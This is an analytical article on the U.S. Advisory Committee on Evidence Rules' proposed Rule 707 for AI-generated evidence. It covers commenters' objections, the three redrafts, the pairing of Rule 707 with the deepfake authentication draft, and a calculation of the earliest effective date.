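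The recent decisions in Capra's memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules do not settle whether Rule 707 is needed. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman mailed herself an Apple AirTag and tracked it to the defendant's home. The appeals court accepted her evidence although she could not explain how the device worked. Capra considered this "exactly the kind of case" that shows the need for Rule 707, but the tag's location looks more like the routine data he said the rule would not cover.

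In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug-trafficking case, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of decrypted messages supported only by a certificate. Defence experts thought AI had probably helped to create the spreadsheets. The judge refused to admit them without more proof of their accuracy, so the authentication rules were enough here. Capra acknowledged the argument that those rules are enough, but thought it risky to depend on such mild rules.

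He had a stronger answer to the Department's claim that existing rules were adequate:

- **Rule 403.** Judges generally assume that evidence is true when they weigh its value against its dangers. In *United States v. Evans* (2013), the Ninth Circuit held that a trial court was wrong to exclude a birth certificate as untrustworthy.
- **Rule 901.** Authentication requires only prima facie proof.
- **Rule 611(a).** This rule lets judges control how parties present evidence. In 2021 Capra had found 25 kinds of action that courts had taken under it, and none involved excluding evidence as unreliable.

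The Department's better argument was therefore that the problem might be rare, which neither side could prove.

### Notice and access to the system

The published note relies on existing notice principles, but the Justice Department pointed out that the civil and criminal disclosure rules for experts mention Rules 702, 703 and 705, not 707. They also require disclosure of an expert's qualifications and previous testimony, which have no obvious equivalent for a machine. The proponent may also be unable to call an expert to defend the machine's output if an opponent attacks it after the deadline for naming experts.

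NACDL wanted discovery provisions to accompany any rule, and the New York City Bar proposed amending Civil Rule 26 and Criminal Rule 16. At the second hearing, Furman asked Abramowitz whether a notice requirement like the one in Rule 404 would help. Abramowitz told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that notice would come too late in his example, because the company would have set up its complaint system long before the lawsuit. He wanted disclosure at the start of the case. In litigation over hair relaxers, he said, new databases kept turning up, and the plaintiffs had less chance to investigate some of them because the case had to keep moving.

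Capra agreed that the text should require reasonable notice. He did not want to wait for a joint project with the civil and criminal committees, which would be slow. He thought existing duties to disclose documents and test results would cover most AI reports.

Access was more contentious. Owens warned that when a vendor keeps its training data and validation secret, even the judge may be unable to tell whether the system is reliable. The Department feared that opponents would demand access to tools that the proponent only licenses. It also argued that a general study by outsiders is "meaningless" because each forensic laboratory must validate software under its own conditions. A laboratory's own tests can show that it uses a program properly, but the Department's argument goes too far because an outside study may find flaws in the program that affect every laboratory.

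Capra left trade secrets to the civil and criminal committees. In the meantime, he endorsed Grimm and Grossman's suggestion that judges require disclosure under a protective order, which restricts who can see the material and how they can use it. In his new drafts of the committee note, he also asked judges to consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators had access to the system, despite Shapiro's objection in November.

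## The 2026 postponement and the earliest possible effective date

To keep to the original timetable, the Advisory Committee had to recommend Rule 707 for final approval when it met in Washington on 7 May 2026. But commenters had objected to the rule's scope and its lack of an expert requirement. Capra drafted substantial changes in response, and the members agreed that the revised rule would need a second round of public comment. Furman said they could either republish it that summer or hold it until the autumn and study it alongside the committee's draft rule on deepfakes.

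### Three redrafts

Capra had prepared three versions, which differ mainly in when the proponent would need an expert:

- **Version One** requires an expert to show the judge that the output is reliable. The expert does not have to appear at trial.
- **Version Two** ordinarily requires an expert for the same purpose, but lets the judge rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances.
- **Version Three** requires an expert both for admissibility and at trial, where the other side can cross-examine.

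Version Three helps the opponent most, but it would in effect duplicate Rule 702. Version One would exclude the output of a system with excellent independent test results if the proponent had no expert to explain those results. Capra described Version Two as a middle ground.

The members preferred Version Two. According to the draft minutes that Furman attached to his report, they wanted more advice on how to define artificial intelligence and how litigants could show that its conclusions are reliable. Shapiro said the Justice Department would rather have no Rule 707. She and Owens, the federal defender from Idaho, still disagreed about whether the problem had reached the courts.

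Judge James Dever, who had succeeded Bates as chair of the Standing Committee, also favoured further study. The members then agreed unanimously to take Version Two to a mini-conference in the autumn, although some of them wanted a better rule and the Department wanted no rule. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, reported that the committee had agreed to "dramatically delay action".

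### What the revised draft changes

Version Two is now the revised draft. It keeps the published draft's main limit, so it covers only output that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. Most of the rest is different:

| Subject | Published draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Machine-generated evidence" | "A product of artificial intelligence" |
| Definition | None | Taken from a 2020 statute |
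| Reliability tests | Cross-reference to Rule 702(a) to (d) | Equivalent tests set out in full |
| Expert | No requirement | Ordinarily needed to establish admissibility |
| Notice to the other side | Committee note only | A condition of admissibility |
| Judicial notice | Committee note only | Exemption in the text |
| Simple scientific instruments | Exempt | No separate exemption |

The draft uses the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020's definition of artificial intelligence as a "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans. The definition does not require a system to learn from data, so it might cover the conventional forensic software that Roth wanted the rule to reach. But the committee note directs judges to a passage in the Act about systems that build models through automated analysis and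 draw inferences from them. That passage fits machine learning better, and a lawyer could use it to argue that older software falls outside the rule. It is also unclear whether the definition covers some uses of generative AI. A chatbot's summary of a thousand emails, for example, is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision.

The proponent must "establish" that the output meets the four tests. The text does not give the standard of proof, but the note confirms that it is a preponderance of the evidence.

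The expert must explain how the system "reliably produced the evidence". Roth read "provide" to mean that the expert need not always testify in person, since parties in hearings on expert evidence can already submit an expert's conclusions in a sworn statement. If she is right, a proponent could satisfy the requirement without live testimony, even at a hearing before the judge.

The exception for other proof is harder to apply. The note gives convincing validation tests and objective studies as examples of what might replace an expert. But when nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the note suggests using both an expert to describe the system's training and studies to show a low error rate. It is therefore unclear whether good test results alone would be enough for an opaque system, where the exception would matter most.

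The note suggests that if the jury receives the output without expert testimony, the opponent could respond with reports, its own expert or evidence that the system has given inconsistent answers. To help the opponent do this, the note says judges should consider what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result.

The proponent must give reasonable notice to give the other side a fair opportunity to respond. The draft sets no deadline and does not require written notice. Roth wanted a good-cause exception, like those in Rules 404 and 807, because a party may not know before trial that it will need the evidence. Without that exception, a party that learns of the need late could be barred from using the evidence even if it did nothing wrong.

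The text exempts "facts that may be judicially noticed", but the note refers to the reliability of an AI process, which is a different thing. A judge might accept the distance between two towns from Google Maps because anyone can check it, without accepting everything else the service produces. Shapiro thought judicial notice was too subjective to protect accepted technology. Roth expected courts to largely agree on what qualifies after a period of transition.

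### Copying a phone and analysing its contents

The discussion of Cellebrite, software that extracts data from phones, is a good test of the new scope. Suppose the police seize a suspected drug dealer's phone, and a detective with no technical training brings two printouts to court.

The first is a copy of the phone's messages and call log. The revised draft does not apply because the software has made no prediction and the detective is reporting what was on the device. Owens accepted that a mirror copy may not need an expert, but the prosecutor would still have to authenticate the copy.

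The second printout comes from an AI tool that analysed the same messages and named one person as the dealer's key contact. The tool inferred this from patterns in the data. A human analyst who offered the same inference would probably have to satisfy Rule 702, so Rule 707 would apply. The prosecutor would have to give notice and ordinarily provide an expert, who might need to show that the tool had been validated on similar phones and could handle slang, deleted messages and shared handsets.

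The published draft would probably have produced the same two results, because a copied message is not equivalent to expert testimony. The new wording mainly reassures people who feared the rule would cover ordinary extractions.

The revision could affect conventional software, though. Suppose the tool calculates a "closeness score" from a fixed formula that weighs the number, length and timing of messages. The published draft covers the score if it amounts to an expert opinion. The revised draft also requires the formula to count as artificial intelligence, and the definition does not settle whether it does.

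Shapiro was concerned about tools that combine AI with other technology. A single report might contain copied messages, automatic transcripts of voice notes and a ranking of contacts. A judge could deal with the messages and the ranking fairly easily. The transcripts would be harder, and their treatment might depend on whether the recording was clear enough for an ordinary listener to check the words.

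### Why the committee paired Rule 707 with the deepfake draft

Rule 707 covers output that the proponent admits came from a machine, while draft Rule 901(c) covers an item that one party presents as genuine and another says is a deepfake. The challenger would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the item. The proponent would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic, instead of meeting only the prima facie standard.

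Both drafts would give the judge a larger role in screening evidence, and both depend on a workable definition of AI. They currently use different definitions. The one in Rule 901(c) comes from a 2023 executive order and covers only generative systems. Furman thought the same technologists and litigators could help with both drafts, and the committee might then publish them together.

The deepfake debate, which came first on 7 May, also strongly affected the timing. Some members thought judges could handle deepfakes as they had always handled forgeries. Others, including Furman, thought deepfakes were different because they are easy to make, hard to detect and likely to have a strong effect on jurors. Furman suggested that publishing Rule 901(c) might bring in useful information. A member objected that the committee normally publishes a rule when it is ready to propose one, and that the public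 would expect the same here, as it had with Rule 707.

As an alternative, Dever suggested a mini-conference like the one the Criminal Rules Committee had held on a working draft of Criminal Rule 17 before publishing it. Furman adopted the idea for deepfakes even though it would mean another year's delay, and the members later added Rule 707 to the programme.

Pairing Rule 707 with Rule 901(c) could delay Rule 707. Of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey that Furman described, only 15 reported a deepfake challenge. That is a reason to wait on Rule 901(c), but it does not show how often parties offer acknowledged AI output without an expert. The committee could still separate the two drafts if one is ready before the other.

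### The June and October meetings

The Standing Committee met on 3 and 4 June 2026 and took no vote on Rule 707. The Advisory Committee had not advanced the proposal, as the law firm Baker Botts reported. In its September report, the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026) listed Rules 707 and 901(c) only as information items under "continued consideration". At the June meeting, it approved the amendment to Rule 609 and agreed to publish the changes to Rules 104 and 902.

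The mini-conference was planned for the Advisory Committee's meeting in Boston on 15 October. Capra had proposed a morning panel of AI experts and another of civil and criminal litigators, with a committee discussion in the afternoon. It was still undecided whether to have the rules at all. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* described the event as a chance to evaluate whether Rules 707 and 901(c) were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable.

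As of 5 December 2026, no official record of the outcome has appeared in minutes, a December report or papers for the Standing Committee's meeting on 5 January 2027. According to the U.S. Courts calendar, papers are posted at least two weeks before each meeting, so the January papers should appear on the U.S. Courts *Agenda Books* page by 22 December. Furman attached the May minutes to his report for the June meeting, and he may do the same with the October minutes.

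Press coverage suggests that the project is losing momentum. According to the summary of Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials were "inching toward mothballing" it. The summary cites the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI, but does not report a vote to abandon either rule. The day after the Boston meeting, International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta as judges considered changes to the rules. Those warnings support the case for Rule 901(c) more than for Rule 707.

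The committee's membership may also have changed since May. Judge Richard Sullivan was due to leave on 30 September, and the roster in the May agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) lists three other members whose terms end in 2026. Unless those terms were renewed, nearly half of the nine people who preferred Version Two may have left.

### Calculating the earliest date

Rule 707 missed the August 2026 publication cycle, and its earliest effective date has slipped by two years. The table shows the timetable it was on, the one it would have followed if republished in 2026, and the earliest one still open to the revised draft:

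| Stage | Published in 2025 | Republished in 2026 | Republished in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | August 2025 | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| Comments close | February 2026 | February 2027 | February 2028 |
| Advisory Committee gives final approval | May 2026 | April 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Standing Committee approves | June 2026 | June 2027 | June 2028 |
| Judicial Conference approves | September 2026 | September 2027 | September 2028 |
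| Supreme Court sends the rule to Congress | By 1 May 2027 | By 1 May 2028 | By 1 May 2029 |
| **Earliest effective date** | **1 December 2027** | **1 December 2028** | **1 December 2029** |

The Advisory Committee held the rule back on 7 May, which ended the first timetable. At that meeting, Furman said that Rule 901(c) could not take effect until 1 December 2028 even if the committee published it that summer. A republished Rule 707 would have had the same earliest effective date, but the Standing Committee approved neither rule for publication in June.

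The last date, 1 December 2029, is a calculation and does not come from the judiciary. It assumes that:

- the Advisory Committee recommends a text by its meeting on 14 April 2027, and the Standing Committee approves publication by its meeting on 8 and 9 June;
- the judiciary keeps to its usual practice of publishing proposals in August;
- the second round of comments does not lead to changes that require a third;
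- every later stage finishes on time, and Congress does not intervene.

This estimate also assumes that the committee continues with the revised draft or another substantially new text. In theory, the committee could revive the published draft without another comment period and save a year, but the minutes of the May meeting do not record anyone suggesting this.

The outcome in Boston cannot make the date earlier under these assumptions. If the committee recommended publication in October, the Standing Committee could approve it on 5 January, but the draft would still not be published until August 2027. If the committee wanted more study, it could decide in April without delaying the earliest effective date. Its next meeting after that is on 3 November 2027, too late for that year's publication, so a decision then would move the earliest date to 1 December 2030. If the committee shelved the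 rule, there would be no effective date.

The calendar also lists an evidence hearing for 11 January 2027. Witnesses can testify only about published proposals, so the hearing does not mean that Rule 707 is open for public comment again.

Jeffrey Bellin's proposal to treat AI statements as hearsay would face much the same timetable, because it would also require an amendment and a round of public comment. It would remove the need for a separate reliability rule and would keep out the finding about the dealer's key contact unless an exception applied. The proposal was not on the committee's agenda in May.

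The long wait is awkward for a rule about AI, because the statutory definition in the revised draft will be almost nine years old by December 2029. Furman's term as chair is due to end in 2027, so someone else may have to lead the committee through the second set of comments.

### Rule 609 and the risk of further delay

Rule 707 may take effect later than the earliest possible date, as the amendment to Rule 609 shows. That amendment went out for comment with Rule 707 and had the same earliest date, 1 December 2027. All but one of the 15 comments on it were strongly supportive, and the Standing Committee approved it unanimously. Law360 reported that it then ran into trouble when the Judicial Conference's senior executive arm intervened. Two favourable committee votes have not secured the original date, though the amendment could still meet it if the Conference and the Supreme Court act in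 time.

The Conference's Executive Committee had also helped prompt the late withdrawal of the changes to Appellate Rule 29, on briefs from outside groups. It feared that making groups disclose contributions from new members would invade those members' privacy. The rules committees removed the disclosure provision and approved a new version in June. They decided the revisions did not need another comment period, so the changes may be delayed by only a year.

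Rule 707 has already been delayed by two years, and it would reach these late stages with less support than Rule 609 had. The Justice Department supported Rule 609 until the autumn of 2026, but it has opposed Rule 707 since the first vote to publish it.
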